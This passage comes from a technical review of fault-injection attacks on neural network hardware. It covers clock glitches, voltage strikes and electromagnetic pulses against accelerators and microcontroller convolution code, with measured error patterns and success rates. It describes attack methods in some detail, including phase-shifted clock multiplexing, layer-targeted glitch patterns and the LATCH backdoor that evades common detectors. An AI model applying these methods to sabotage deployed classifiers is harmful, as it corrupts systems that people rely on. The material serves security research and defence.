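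The team also changed the order of the MACs, keeping the weights and inputs the same, and measured the effect. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, which could have another cause, such as some layers processing larger numbers. Inputs that have passed through ReLU are never negative, so the sign of each product depends on the weight, and the best order for a single output is to process all the non-negative weights first. The array computes several output channels together in the same order, so the team also grouped channels with similar patterns of signs. On two common image classifiers, reordering alone reduced the timing error rate by a factor of 4.9 on average, and reordering with grouping reduced it by a factor of 7.8. For some layers the reduction reached a factor of 37.9.

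A shortened cycle can also cause a large error when the correct sum keeps the same sign. When an adder computes 5 + (−3), a carry has to pass through all the upper bits to turn the ones of the negative number into zeros. If the clock edge comes before the carry has finished, the accumulator can capture a large negative number instead of 2.

### How many bits are at risk

Maras and colleagues measured how the number of reliable bits depends on the clock period. At 0.5 volts, below the normal 0.7, their array worked correctly at 1 GHz even with unfavourable variation between transistors. At higher frequencies, the top bits of the 24-bit accumulator became unreliable first. The table gives their figures, and its last column shows the value of the lowest unreliable bit.

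| Clock frequency | Clock period | Reliable low-order bits | Value of the first unreliable bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 GHz | 1.00 ns | 24 | None |
| 1.2 GHz | 0.83 ns | 22 | 4,194,304 |
| 1.4 GHz | 0.71 ns | 19 | 524,288 |
| 1.6 GHz | 0.63 ns | 17 | 131,072 |
| 1.8 GHz | 0.56 ns | 14 | 16,384 |
| 2.0 GHz | 0.50 ns | 11 | 2,048 |

If a clock glitch behaves in the same way, an edge that comes slightly too early would cause a few very large errors, and a much earlier edge would cause more errors, including smaller ones. The exact numbers apply only to this design and voltage, and they also depend on variation between transistors. When Maras and colleagues left this variation out of the simulation, nearly all the errors were in the top seven bits, but with strong variation, some began as low as the 12th bit.

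Calculations with 4-bit weights and inputs had almost the same probability of a wrong result as those with 8-bit ones, even though their products are shorter. Maras and colleagues explain that many paths in a MAC unit switch at the same time, so the upper bits, including the copies of the sign, can jump between 0 and 1 before they settle. A register that captures these bits before they settle stores whatever values they have at that moment, and the number of bits in the operands has little influence on this.

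Some timing errors produce plausible values. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) modelled a systolic array with the same operand and accumulator widths in an older 22-nanometre process. At 0.85 volts, just below the normal 0.9, some of the errors fell within the range of values that the network normally produces, so a simple check for implausibly large numbers would miss them.

### Why the same early edge can have different effects

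Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators*, name two factors that determine whether a timing error occurs in a given cycle. The inputs determine which paths through the logic are active, and operating conditions such as voltage, temperature and age determine how slow those paths are. A clock glitch shortens the time available for signals to travel along the paths, without changing either factor.

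Whether an error occurs also depends on what the registers held in the previous cycle. The logic still carries the signals of the last addition when the new one begins, so a late bit causes no error if its old value was already right. But such a bit can also change to a wrong value and back within a cycle, when a new operand reaches it before the carry does.

Chamberlin, Gerber and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Timing Error Characteristics from Overclocked Systolic Multiply–Accumulate Arrays in FPGAs*, observed this dependence on a real chip. They built a 2 × 2 systolic array on an FPGA development board, used it to multiply small matrices of 8-bit numbers, and raised the clock from 125 to 450 MHz in steps of 5 MHz. The board's processor ran at its normal speed on a separate clock so that it could collect the results reliably.

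At 400 MHz, multiplying by the identity matrix, which contains only ones and zeros, gave correct results every time. Two other pairs of matrices produced single-bit errors, and a pair containing only prime numbers produced seven wrong bits across its results. Errors first appeared at 325 MHz (a 3.1 ns cycle) for the prime matrices and at 415 MHz (2.4 ns) for the identity matrix. On the same circuit, a 2.7 ns cycle would therefore have corrupted the prime multiplication but not the identity one.

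Higher bits generally failed at lower frequencies, as the carry explanation predicts, and the lowest three bits never failed. However, with the prime numbers, the second-highest bit failed before the highest, and in two of the four tests bit 5 stayed correct at higher frequencies than bit 4. Long carries explain the general pattern well, but the exact order also depends on how the design software places the circuit on the chip.

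The errors were repeatable. In Chamberlin and colleagues' first experiment, with 4,000 runs at each frequency, a result took only one or two different wrong values at most frequencies, and never more than seven, out of 131,071 possible. The team concludes that random errors, which many simulations use, are a poor model of real hardware. They also consider the single flipped bit, another common simplification, a poor model because it matched only the mildest errors.

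This suggests that an attacker who glitches the same cycle of the same inference twice could get the same wrong number both times. In the experiment, however, the software reset the array before every calculation, so the registers always had the same previous contents. In a convolution, these contents depend on the image, so the same glitch would probably cause different errors for different images. The example matrices also contained no negative numbers, so the results provide little evidence about sign flips. Chamberlin and colleagues also switched off the FPGA's DSP slices and built the multipliers from ordinary logic, which may fail in a different order.

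In their measurements, the first error in any experiment came at 315 MHz, although the design software guaranteed correct operation only up to 135 MHz. The software calculates this limit for the slowest path in the circuit at the least favourable temperature and voltage, and none of the test matrices used that path. Exceeding the calculated limit therefore does not always cause a wrong result, and an attacker may have to shorten the clock cycle much more than the limit suggests.

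### From a wrong sum to a stored value

Rescaling the finished sum and clipping it to 8 bits removes some errors and limits the size of the others. In the constructed example below, the correct sum is 1,200, and the hardware divides by 128, rounds to the nearest integer, clips the result and applies ReLU.

| Error in the sum | Sum | Divided by 128 and rounded | After clipping | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
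| None | 1,200 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| +8 | 1,208 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| +2,048 | 3,248 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| +16,384 | 17,584 | 137 | 127 | 127 |
| +4,194,304 | 4,195,504 | 32,777 | 127 | 127 |
| −16,384 | −15,184 | −119 | −119 | 0 |

Rounding removes any error between −112 and +15, such as +8, and leaves the stored value at 9, so a fault in the lowest bits of this sum usually has no effect. Larger errors can saturate the output, which means they push it to its maximum. An error of 16,384, which is one wrong bit at position 14, is enough to do this, and an error 256 times as large gives the same result.

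Clock glitches produce errors in both directions, but in a layer followed by ReLU, positive errors should cause most of the large changes. A large positive error raises the stored value from 9 to 127, while an equally large negative error lowers it only from 9 to 0, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. If the correct sum had already been negative, a further negative error would have changed nothing, since the output would have been zero anyway.

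Li and colleagues report a similar pattern for language models, which consist mainly of matrix multiplications. Errors in the low bits had a negligible effect, and the effect of errors in higher bits eventually stopped growing because the hardware converts the sums back to fewer bits.

In *Enhancing DNN Accelerator Integrity via Selective and Permuted Recomputation*, Ordoñez and Yang (2024) used the same KV260 set-up as before to glitch the DPU during the final fully connected layer of ResNet50. Some of the wrong raw class scores were very near 127 or −128, the limits of the signed 8-bit range, which fits large errors in the sum followed by clipping. Clipping would hide the size of the original errors. Negative scores remain because this layer has no ReLU to remove them.

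### One faulty cycle across the whole accelerator

A DPU performs many MACs in parallel, so one early edge can affect many outputs. AMD's *Architecture of the DPUCZDX8G* (2023), part of the product guide, describes three kinds of parallelism. Pixel parallelism (PP) is the number of positions in the feature map that the DPU processes together. Input-channel parallelism (ICP) is the number of input channels whose products it adds in one cycle, and output-channel parallelism (OCP) is the number of kernels it applies at the same time. The largest version has a PP of 8 and an ICP and OCP of 16 each, so the number of operations per cycle is

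$$2 \times PP \times ICP \times OCP = 2 \times 8 \times 16 \times 16 = 4{,}096$$

The factor of 2 appears because AMD counts each MAC's multiplication and addition separately, so the DPU performs 2,048 MACs per cycle. The 2,048 products feed only PP × OCP = 128 output sums, each receiving 16 products, one from each of 16 input channels. Ordoñez and Yang write in *Derailed* that the DPU can compute up to 4,096 intermediate results at a time, but this does not mean 4,096 separate outputs.

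A 3 × 3 kernel over 64 input channels needs 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 products for each output. At 16 products per cycle, this takes 36 cycles, ignoring any time the DPU spends waiting for data. One bad cycle therefore corrupts one of the 36 contributions to each of up to 128 outputs, and the error remains in each sum even if the other 35 contributions are correct. In the first section's feature map of 56 by 56 positions and 64 channels, 128 outputs are about 0.06 per cent of the layer. They cover eight positions in 16 channels, so the damage is concentrated in one small area of the image.

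The smallest version of the DPU has a PP of 4 and an ICP and OCP of 8. It works on 32 outputs at a time and needs 72 cycles for the same kernel, so a single bad cycle would affect a quarter as many outputs.

These figures are upper limits, because some sums will still be correct where the carries were short or the upper bits did not have to change. The DSP slices on the KV260 also run at twice the frequency of the control unit. If AMD's count refers to the slower clock, a single early edge on the DSP clock might disturb only half of the products.

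In Ordoñez and Yang's tests on the fully connected layer, a single glitch changed more class scores as the OCP rose from 8 to 12 to 16, which supports the general idea. This layer has only one position, so pixel parallelism adds no outputs, and the formula predicts 16 affected scores at an OCP of 16 instead of 128. The figure of 128 for convolutional layers follows from the architecture, but they did not record the individual values of a glitched feature map.

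The short duration of a glitch limits the damage to each output. Under ageing or low voltage, every MAC carries some risk, and Zhang and colleagues estimate the probability that an output is wrong as

$$P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a timing error in the $i$-th of $N$ MACs. With 576 MACs and a probability of only 0.1 per cent for each, about 44 per cent of the outputs would be wrong. A glitch that affects a single MAC makes all the other probabilities practically zero, so the risk for the output is simply the risk in that one step.

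Maras and colleagues show how harmful repeated errors can be. They took error rates from their simulated circuit and inserted matching errors into the feature maps of ResNet-50. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent even when only one MAC unit violated its timing. That unit would keep making errors throughout every inference, in many layers. A clock glitch may make many units fail together, but only for a cycle or two, so the later layers are much more likely to absorb the error.

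## What a glitch does to convolution code on a microcontroller

A microcontroller performs one or two operations per clock cycle, compared with thousands on a DPU, and between them it runs instructions that load numbers, count and jump. A glitch can affect any instruction, so the damage ranges from one wrong value to a feature map that is almost entirely missing. The experiments on convolution code described below used electromagnetic pulses, voltage glitches and a laser. Clock-glitch experiments on microcontrollers have used other programs, but they show which faults an early clock edge can cause.

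### Faults in a nested loop

The program below computes a convolutional layer. The sizes on the right come from the first layer of a small clothing classifier that Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) attacked in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*. The layer's input is a single greyscale image.

```
for each kernel k:                          # 32 kernels
    for each row r:                         # 28 rows
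        for each column c:                  # 28 columns
            sum = bias[k]
            for each weight w in kernel k:  # 9 weights
                x = input value under w
                product = w * x
                sum = sum + product
            output[k][r][c] = rescale_and_clip(sum)
```

The feature map has 32 × 28 × 28 = 25,088 values, and each one takes nine MACs.

If the processor skips a multiplication, `product` still holds the previous product, and the next line adds it a second time. In the first section's example, where the correct sum was 8, skipping the last multiplication would add −2 again instead of 5, making the sum 1. Many processors can multiply and add in a single instruction. Skipping that instruction usually leaves the product out, making the sum 3. In both cases, one value of the feature map is wrong.

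If the glitch skips a store instruction, the processor computes the sum correctly but never writes it to the feature map. That memory location keeps its old value, perhaps from another layer or from the previous image. Again only one value is affected, and the fault does no harm if the old value happens to be close to the correct one.

The effect of a corrupted register depends on what the register holds. A wrong running sum corrupts one output. A wrong address can make the program read or write the wrong memory locations many times in a row, and a wrong counter can make it repeat or skip loop iterations.

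An early loop exit can do the most damage. If the processor skips the jump back at the end of a pass, it continues with the code after the loop. The table shows the largest possible effect in this layer.

| Fault | What happens | Values affected, out of 25,088 |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped multiply | A product is missing or replaced by the previous one | 1 |
| Skipped store | An old number stays in memory | 1 |
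| Corrupted running sum | The error remains in the final sum | 1 |
| Early exit from the loop over weights | Later products are missing | 1 |
| Early exit from the loop over columns | The rest of the row is missing | 27 |
| Early exit from the loop over rows | The rest of the channel is missing | 756 |
| Early exit from the loop over kernels | All later channels are missing | 24,304 |

The effect of an early exit also depends on the order of the loops. If the program went through the positions in the outer loops and the kernels inside them, an early exit from the outermost loop would leave the lower part of the image uncomputed in every channel.

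Skipping neighbouring instructions can have very different effects. In Gaine and colleagues' compiled program, eleven instructions close the kernel loop. If the processor skips the last one, the jump, it doesn't compute any of the remaining kernels. If it skips the instruction that adds one to the counter, it probably just computes the same kernel again, which wastes some time.

### Replaced instructions on an 8-bit chip

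Balasch and colleagues glitched the clock of five smart cards, each containing an 8-bit ATMega163 microcontroller. They shortened one clock cycle per run, varying its length in 1 ns steps down to 15 ns, and worked out what the chip had executed from the contents of its memory and registers. They found that the glitch could replace an instruction with a different one instead of removing it.

This chip fetches the next instruction from program memory while it executes the current one. Each instruction tested is a 16-bit code. If the clock edge comes before the new code has fully arrived, some of the captured bits still belong to the old code, much like the late bits in an accelerator's adder. In one test, the chip fetched a conditional jump and then an instruction that sets register 26 to 255. The table shows what the chip executed instead of the second instruction as the clock cycle became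 shorter.

| Length of the cycle | Code captured | Instruction executed |
|---|---|---|
| 61 ns | 1110 1111 1010 1111 | Set register 26 to 255 (correct) |
| 57 ns | 1110 1110 1010 1111 | Set register 26 to 239 |
| 56 ns | 1110 1100 1010 1111 | Set register 26 to 207 |
| 52 ns | 1110 0000 1010 1111 | Set register 26 to 15 |
| 45 ns | 1110 0000 0000 1001 | Set register 16 to 9 |
| 32 ns | 1000 0000 0000 1001 | Load a number from memory into register 0 |
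| 15 ns | 1111 0000 0000 1001 | The conditional jump again |

With a 15 ns cycle, the old code remained unchanged. With a 32 ns cycle, two bits that are 1 in both the old and new codes came out as 0, so the result isn't always a simple mixture of the two.

In a convolution, repeating the previous instruction in place of an addition could look exactly like a skip. If the previous instruction is a multiplication, the chip would multiply the same numbers twice and never add the product. If it is another addition, the chip would add one number twice. Someone who sees only the final sum may not be able to tell which of these happened.

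Shorter glitches also caused arithmetic errors. Glitching a subtraction followed by an addition produced wrong results at cycle lengths of 27 ns and below. The size of the error was not random and depended on the instruction, its registers and the cycle length.

Loading a number from memory takes two cycles on this chip, and such instructions gave the most stable faults. A glitch in the first cycle made the chip read from the wrong address. In the second cycle, errors began at 67 ns, when one bit could no longer change from 0 to 1, so 255 became 239. At 49 ns or less, the data bus, the set of wires that carries the number, did not change at all. In a convolution, this could replace a weight with the last number on the bus, such as the pixel value loaded just before it.

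Other chips may respond differently. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* reports clock glitches on a newer microcontroller running small decision-making programs. Glitches on a plain load from a table had no observable effect, perhaps because the load took only one cycle, but glitches on a jump or return instruction changed which part of the program ran.

### Measured and simulated glitches on a small network

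Alkema compared real clock glitches with simulated instruction skips on a Cortex-M4, a 32-bit Arm processor core common in microcontrollers. The network classified handwritten digits and was fully connected, with 784 inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs. It had no convolutional layers, but each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum in a loop, as a convolution does for each output.

Each glitch came at most 60 clock cycles after a signal inside this loop, while the chip was processing an image of the digit zero. Most glitches that affected the outputs changed them too little to alter the predicted digit. Some left all ten outputs at zero, and a small number caused a wrong prediction. Most faults recurred in only about 5 to 10 per cent of attempts with the same settings.

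Alkema lists two glitches that shifted all ten class scores, and every shift in one is almost exactly twice the corresponding shift in the other. For instance, the score for the digit 4 rose by 3.62 after one glitch and 1.81 after the other, while the score for 8 fell by 4.46 and 2.23. This would be expected if both glitches corrupted the same hidden neuron, because its value contributes to every class score in a fixed proportion.

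A hidden neuron in this network passes its sum through a sigmoid, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 and turns a sum of zero into 0.5. If the correct output was close to 0 or 1, the smaller error could come from a sum of zero. This could happen, for instance, if the loop ended before it had added any nonzero products, since the first products come from black pixels at the edge of the picture and are zero. The larger error would then be a change from near 0 to near 1, or the reverse.

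A third glitch must have worked differently. It raised the score for the digit 5 from 3.18 to 131,075.19, making 5 the prediction, and left the other nine scores unchanged. The increase is $2^{17}$ (131,072), apart from rounding. A wrong hidden value would have shifted the other scores too, so this glitch probably put a wrong number directly into the register or memory location for that score.

To simulate a skip, Alkema stopped the program with a debugger at the estimated position of the glitch, jumped over one or more instructions and let the program continue. None of these runs reproduced the measured outputs. Alkema suggests that clock glitches may do more than skip whole instructions, which is consistent with the 8-bit chip, where glitches replaced instructions.

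But the failed simulations are weak evidence against skips, because Alkema could not determine exactly where the glitches had occurred. The glitch tool adds a short delay, and the processor may need one to three extra cycles after a jump. The debugger could not run during a real glitch or start a fault halfway through an instruction. Some simulated skips may therefore have been the right kind of fault but in the wrong place.

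The network also used floating-point numbers, which the chip processed with library routines that take many cycles per operation. Some glitches produced infinite or undefined values in the hidden layer. These values cannot occur in a quantized network that uses integers.

### Ending the kernel loop early

Gaine and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses to test an early exit from the kernel loop on real convolution code, running on a Cortex-M4 at 100 MHz (10 ns per clock cycle). The program sent a signal to synchronize the pulse, and the probe had to be above a sensitive area of 200 by 100 micrometres on the 4 by 4 millimetre chip.

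The classifier had two convolutional layers and sorted pictures of clothing into ten categories. Gaine and colleagues first simulated skipping the jump at the end of the kernel loop in the first layer. They repeated this for different kernels, on five sets of 100 images, and then applied real pulses while the chip processed one of these sets. Without a fault, the chip classified 77 of those 100 images correctly. The accuracies under attack also count all the images, including those the network misclassified without a fault.

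When the loop ended after the 17th of the 32 kernels, 15 channels, or 11,760 values, were missing, but accuracy in the simulation was still between 75 and 82 per cent. Earlier exits reduced accuracy more. The team also tried a laser once, at the first kernel, and accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the same as guessing at random among ten categories.

The results with real pulses were almost identical to the simulation. Accuracy was sometimes a few points higher because a pulse failed to cause the skip. It was much lower at the 14th and 19th kernels because the board crashed, so those two drops do not reflect the effect of missing channels.

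Gaine and colleagues suggest that the network has more kernels than it needs and that the first ones capture most of the useful features. The first claim is plausible, since engineers can often remove many kernels from a trained network without losing much accuracy. The second may be specific to this network, because training does not normally sort kernels by importance. In another network, the 20th kernel could matter more than the second.

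The close match with the simulation is good evidence that the pulses prevented the jump, but they may also have affected other instructions. *Experimental Analysis of the Electromagnetic Instruction Skip Fault Model* reports that one pulse can skip several consecutive instructions. If a pulse skipped both the jump and the comparison of the counter with its limit, the loop would end in the same way.

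### One feature-map byte set to 127

Hommes and colleagues wanted to change a single value and leave the rest of the feature map intact. They call their attack LATCH. It uses electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches on Cortex-M4 chips, which ran networks built with Arm's own library of optimized routines. In these routines, much of the convolution consists of an instruction called SMLAD, which performs two multiplications and adds both products to a running sum:

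$$s = a_0 b_0 + a_1 b_1 + c$$

Here $c$ is the old sum, $s$ is the new one, and the other letters stand for two pairs of inputs and weights.

An electromagnetic pulse during one SMLAD instruction in the second convolutional layer set one byte of the feature map to 127, its maximum, and left the other values unchanged. Skipping the same SMLAD in an emulator, software that imitates the processor, also gave 127, but skipping the instruction before or after it gave other results. This supports the view that the pulse caused the processor to skip the SMLAD.

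Leaving out two products would not normally push a value to 127. A possible explanation is that SMLAD can write the new sum to a different register from the old sum. After a skip, that register would still contain an unrelated number. If that number were large and the program used it as the sum, clipping would reduce it to 127.

Some of the other faults were clearly not skips. When a pulse hit the instruction that loads a pixel whose value is 73, the register contained 0 afterwards. A skipped load would have left the previous pixel's value, 54.

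The table gives the fault success rate for each target, which is the share of attempts that produced the intended value. Attempts that had no effect or restarted the chip count as failures. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Target | Images | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an input pixel | MNIST | 34.3% | 32.2% |
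| First convolutional layer, basic routine | MNIST | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Second convolutional layer, fast routine | MNIST | 17.8% | 100% |
| One SMLAD in the second layer | MNIST | 13.0% | No result |
| Second convolutional layer, fast routine | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 100% |

The team measured these rates using settings it had already selected in a search, with a timing signal from the program. They do not measure how often an unprepared attacker would succeed. They are also not proof that voltage glitches are generally better, because the team tested the two methods on different boards. The chip in the voltage experiments ran at 7.37 MHz instead of 32 MHz, which may have made it easier to hit the right instruction. For the SMLAD target, half of the first successes came within six attempts.

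A single fault of this kind did not measurably reduce the accuracy of an ordinary model. The later layers masked the error, even though 127 is the largest error that clipping allows when the correct value is zero. In Gaine and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the loss of nearly all channels in the first layer reduced a network's accuracy to chance.

LATCH changes predictions only if the attacker has already planted a backdoor in the network, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger. In one version, the attacker overwrites the value at a chosen place in the feature map with 127 for 10 per cent of the training examples and changes their labels to the class the attacker wants, so the network learns to connect the two. In another, the attacker edits the weights of a trained network so that a 127 in that place produces a very high score for the chosen class.

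Without a fault, the tampered digit classifiers were between 97.4 and 99.4 per cent accurate. In the tests on the chips, every fault that produced the intended value also led to the attacker's class. The whole attack therefore succeeds about as often as the fault does, which is 13 per cent of attempts for the SMLAD target.

This kind of backdoor is also hard to find before deployment, because most detection methods look for suspicious patterns in the input image. Hommes and colleagues tried four common detectors. All four found a digit classifier's backdoor when the trigger was an input pixel, but only one did when the trigger was in the second convolutional layer. For CIFAR-10, three detected the pixel trigger and none detected the second-layer trigger.

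### How far the results apply to clock glitches

Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier fault attacks on neural networks, and none of them used a clock glitch against convolution code on a microcontroller. Five used clock glitches, three of them against FPGAs. The other two, by Fukuda and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, attacked a microcontroller's softmax or sigmoid function.

An early loop exit is the result most likely to carry over to convolution code. Both softmax attacks used a clock glitch to skip the jump at the end of a loop, and Lee and colleagues did this on a Cortex-M4, the same processor design that Gaine and colleagues used. A convolution loop ends with the same kind of jump, so a well-timed glitch should be able to end it early too.

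It is less certain that a clock glitch could set a single byte to 127. An electromagnetic pulse acts on a small region of the chip, but an early clock edge reaches the whole chip and might corrupt other values at the same time. The voltage results are more relevant because a voltage glitch also affects the whole chip. However, in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, voltage glitches changed the number that a program loaded from a table, while clock glitches did not. Copying a pixel consists of loads and stores, so the faults in that step may be hard to reproduce with a clock glitch on some chips.

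Timing also makes a large difference. In Gaine and colleagues' first layer, the kernel loop reaches its closing jump 32 times per image, while the program performs 225,792 MACs. A clock glitch at a random moment is therefore far more likely to hit the work on a single output than the closing jump, where it would end the kernel loop. It would corrupt at most a few values, and the LATCH experiments suggest that an ordinary network would often still give the same prediction.

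## Experiments on the convolutional layers of image classifiers

One corrupted value rarely changes an ordinary network's prediction, but an attacker who controls the clock can repeat the glitch thousands of times during one inference. Liu, Chang and colleagues did this on an FPGA accelerator in *Imperceptible Misclassification Attack on Deep Learning Accelerator by Glitch Injection* (2020), causing eight large image classifiers to misclassify almost every image. Two other teams caused timing violations through the power supply, with much weaker effects. One lowered a small classifier's accuracy by 14 percentage points, and the other found no accuracy loss at the accelerator's normal speed.

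### Nine classifiers on a DPU

The target was a DPU on a Zynq UltraScale+, a Xilinx chip that combines processors with an FPGA. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of machine learning and hardware security, lists the nine networks as VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet121, four versions of Inception and two of MobileNet. All nine were trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

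The DSP slices in a DPU have their own fast clock, and the team placed a multiplexer in its path. The multiplexer received the normal clock and a copy shifted by 90 degrees. A counter controlled the switching between the two, which set the number and frequency of glitched cycles. The rest of the DPU kept its regular clock, so the glitches corrupted only the multiply-accumulate operations.

Ordoñez and Yang's later circuit used a shift of 270 degrees, but the early edges are similar. Switching back from the copy shifted by a quarter period can leave three quarters of a period between two rising edges, the same interval as in their circuit. Depending on the timing, switching to the copy could leave even less time.

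Liu, Chang and colleagues considered two attackers. The first knows nothing about the network and glitches 10 per cent of the clock cycles. This caused a misclassification rate above 98 per cent on eight of the nine networks. This attacker has no reason to target a particular layer, so the counter's settings presumably determined which calculations went wrong.

The second attacker knows the network and the images, and can search for the clock cycles that matter most for a given image. Glitching at most 1.7 per cent of the cycles was enough to make ResNet50 misclassify every test image. According to the survey, this attacker succeeded against all nine networks, whatever their size, speed or original accuracy.

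The survey does not name the network that resisted the first attacker. In their summary of the experiment, Ordoñez and Yang list MobileNet, DenseNet and ResNet50 among those that reached 98 per cent. If their list is accurate, the exception was VGG16, one of the Inception networks or one of the two MobileNets. It may have fallen only slightly short of 98 per cent.

The survey also leaves open whether the 98 per cent includes pictures that a network would have misclassified anyway, but this makes little difference. Under attack, a network that is normally right on 72 per cent of pictures would be right on less than 2 per cent if the figure covers all pictures, and on less than 1.5 per cent if it covers only those the network classifies correctly without the attack. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right on 0.1 per cent.

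### The share of glitched cycles as a measure of effort

Ordoñez and Yang use "glitch intensity" to mean the percentage of inference time during which an attacker glitches the clock. On their KV260, one ResNet50 inference took 8.5 ms at 500 MHz, or about 4.3 million DSP clock cycles. An intensity of 10 per cent therefore means about 430,000 glitched cycles, and 1.7 per cent means about 72,000. Liu, Chang and colleagues describe their glitches as infrequent, although an intensity of 10 per cent means glitching one cycle in ten.

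A rough calculation shows why this is so destructive. The largest DPU needs 36 cycles for each output of a 3 × 3 convolution over 64 input channels. If a share $g$ of all cycles contains a glitch, spread at random, the probability that at least one falls within those 36 cycles is

$$P = 1 - (1-g)^{36}$$

For 10 per cent, this gives 98 per cent, so nearly every value in the feature map is exposed to at least one early edge. For 1.7 per cent it gives 46 per cent, and for 0.1 per cent only 3.5 per cent. Some early edges do no harm, so fewer values would be wrong. But later layers are exposed in the same way, and the layers before them have already corrupted their inputs.

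Earlier work by part of the same group suggests that far fewer errors can be enough. Liu, Wang and Chang (2019), in *Vulnerability analysis on noise-injection based hardware attack on deep neural networks*, found that disturbing as little as 0.1 per cent of the values, or one value per channel, could change the predictions of Inception, ResNet and DenseNet networks. Over 65 per cent of the networks' computational layers had this weakness. In a feature map of 56 by 56 positions and 64 channels, 0.1 per cent is about 200 values. One faulty clock cycle on the largest DPU can affect up to 128 values, so at best two well-placed faulty cycles could be enough. An attacker who knows neither the network nor the image cannot target the errors this way and has to rely on causing more of them.

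Intensity, the share of clock cycles that are glitched, does not show where the glitches fall or how early each clock edge comes. It also depends on how a circuit produces the glitches, because a long period on a phase-shifted clock may include hundreds of cycles of normal length. Ordoñez and Yang criticise 10 per cent as a high intensity, and they reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 10 per cent with one 4 ns glitch in its final fully connected layer, which affected two cycles out of 4.3 million. But they needed thousands of trial runs to find the right moment, which the intensity figure does not reflect, and their glitch left more correct predictions than the 2020 attack did.

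### What "leaves no trace" means

Liu, Chang and colleagues claim that their attack leaves no trace. They contrast it with attacks that alter a network's stored weights, which leave evidence in memory and can produce noticeable patterns in the outputs. A clock glitch does not change the weights, so a later comparison with the original file will show no changes.

The claim does not cover the time of the attack, when a timing sensor beside the multipliers could detect the early clock edges. In this experiment, the glitch circuit also stayed on the FPGA, where someone inspecting the chip's configuration could find it.

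A classifier that mislabels 98 per cent of its pictures would soon attract attention, even if the cause remained hard to find. The attack is more likely to go unnoticed when the attacker glitches only selected inferences, because a user who sees one wrong label may take it for an ordinary mistake.

### Objects seen from changing viewpoints

The second attacker in the 2020 experiment had to know the exact picture, but photographs of the same object vary with angle and light. In *Stealthy and Robust Glitch Injection Attack on Deep Learning Accelerator*, a sequel that appeared online in December 2020, Liu, Chang and Zhang tested whether glitches prepared with one photograph would also work on other photographs of the same object. They used the DPU of a Xilinx ZCU102 development board and four networks: ResNet50, Inception v4, MobileNet v2 and VGG16.

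In trial runs before the attack, the attacker applies many glitch patterns to each layer. Each pattern specifies which of the layer's cycles contain a glitch. The attacker keeps the patterns that change the label of the one available photograph. The attack's covert mode uses the successful pattern with the fewest glitched cycles. Its robust mode picks the layer with the most successful patterns and uses that layer's successful pattern with the most glitched cycles.

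Suppose three patterns succeed on one layer, with 2, 40 and 300 glitched cycles, and five succeed on another, with 6, 50, 200, 900 and 1,500. The covert mode would use the pattern with 2 glitched cycles on the first layer, and the robust mode would use the one with 1,500 on the second.

The test images showed 118 objects from the Amsterdam Library of Object Images under 25 viewing angles, 24 lighting directions and 12 colour temperatures. These add up to the 61 conditions the paper reports, so the team apparently changed one property at a time. Combining all three would have given 7,200 conditions per object, many of them harder than any in the test.

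In the covert mode, two glitches among ten thousand to a million cycles succeeded 55.1 to 71.7 per cent of the time, depending on the network. Liu, Chang and Zhang report that this success rate was more than 16.3 per cent higher than that of existing inconspicuous adversarial examples. The robust mode succeeded more than 96.2 per cent of the time on all four networks. Its glitch intensity was 1.4 per cent on average and 10.2 per cent at most, so against some targets it needed about as many glitched cycles as the attacker with no knowledge.

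The difference between the modes is plausible because the values in the computation change with the viewpoint, and so do the errors that the glitches cause. Two glitches that are just enough to change the label of one photograph may therefore fail on the next. A pattern with thousands of glitches can lose some of its effect and still do so.

These rates are hard to interpret fully because a network may change its label for an object when the angle changes by 60 degrees even without an attack, and the survey doesn't report how often this happens. The attacker must also prepare a pattern for each object and apply it at the right point during inference. But needing only one photograph is an advantage over adversarial objects, whose designers usually need many pictures of the target taken under different conditions.

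### Voltage strikes on a digit classifier

In *DeepStrike* (2021), Luo, Gongye and colleagues criticise the first of these clock-glitch attacks for requiring full knowledge of the network, but this is true only of the attacker who needed 1.7 per cent. They wanted an attack that needed neither this knowledge nor access to the clock, so they used voltage drops on a shared FPGA.

The victim was LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional layers, one pooling layer and two fully connected layers. It ran on a PYNQ-Z1 development board using 8-bit numbers and correctly classified 96.17 per cent of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The attacker's circuit was on the same FPGA as the network but had no access to its inputs, outputs or clock.

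To time the strikes, the attacker measured how far a signal travelled along a chain of gates within a fixed time. This distance shrinks when heavy computation in the victim circuit lowers the voltage. In a trial with three layers, the readings fluctuated much more during the convolutional layers than during pooling, and they settled between layers. A stored schedule then triggered 10 ns strikes during the chosen layer. The power-wasting circuit used about 15 per cent of the FPGA's logic. It passed the standard design-rule checks because a storage element interrupted each oscillating loop.

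The second convolutional layer was the most sensitive. Aiming 4,500 strikes at it reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points, to about 82 per cent. The same number of strikes at random moments throughout the inference did much less damage, so aiming at a layer helped. These accuracies count all test images, including the few that the network misclassified without an attack.

Layers are hard to compare directly because those that take longer to run leave room for more strikes. The second convolutional layer was larger and took longer to run than the first, which partly explains its greater maximum accuracy loss. But strikes on the first fully connected layer, which took the longest of all, reduced accuracy much less than the same number of strikes on the second convolutional layer.

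Luo, Gongye and colleagues attribute this to the type of error. When they tested DSP slices separately, some faulty slices returned the result for the previous input, and others returned numbers with no obvious pattern. In the first case, the correct product arrives one cycle late, and they suggest that the long sums of a fully connected layer can absorb the delay. They think convolutional layers, which perform more multiplications, have more of the patternless errors. The test used random inputs rather than data from either layer, so it supports the existence of both errors but cannot show which layer has more of each.

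### An accelerator that kept its accuracy

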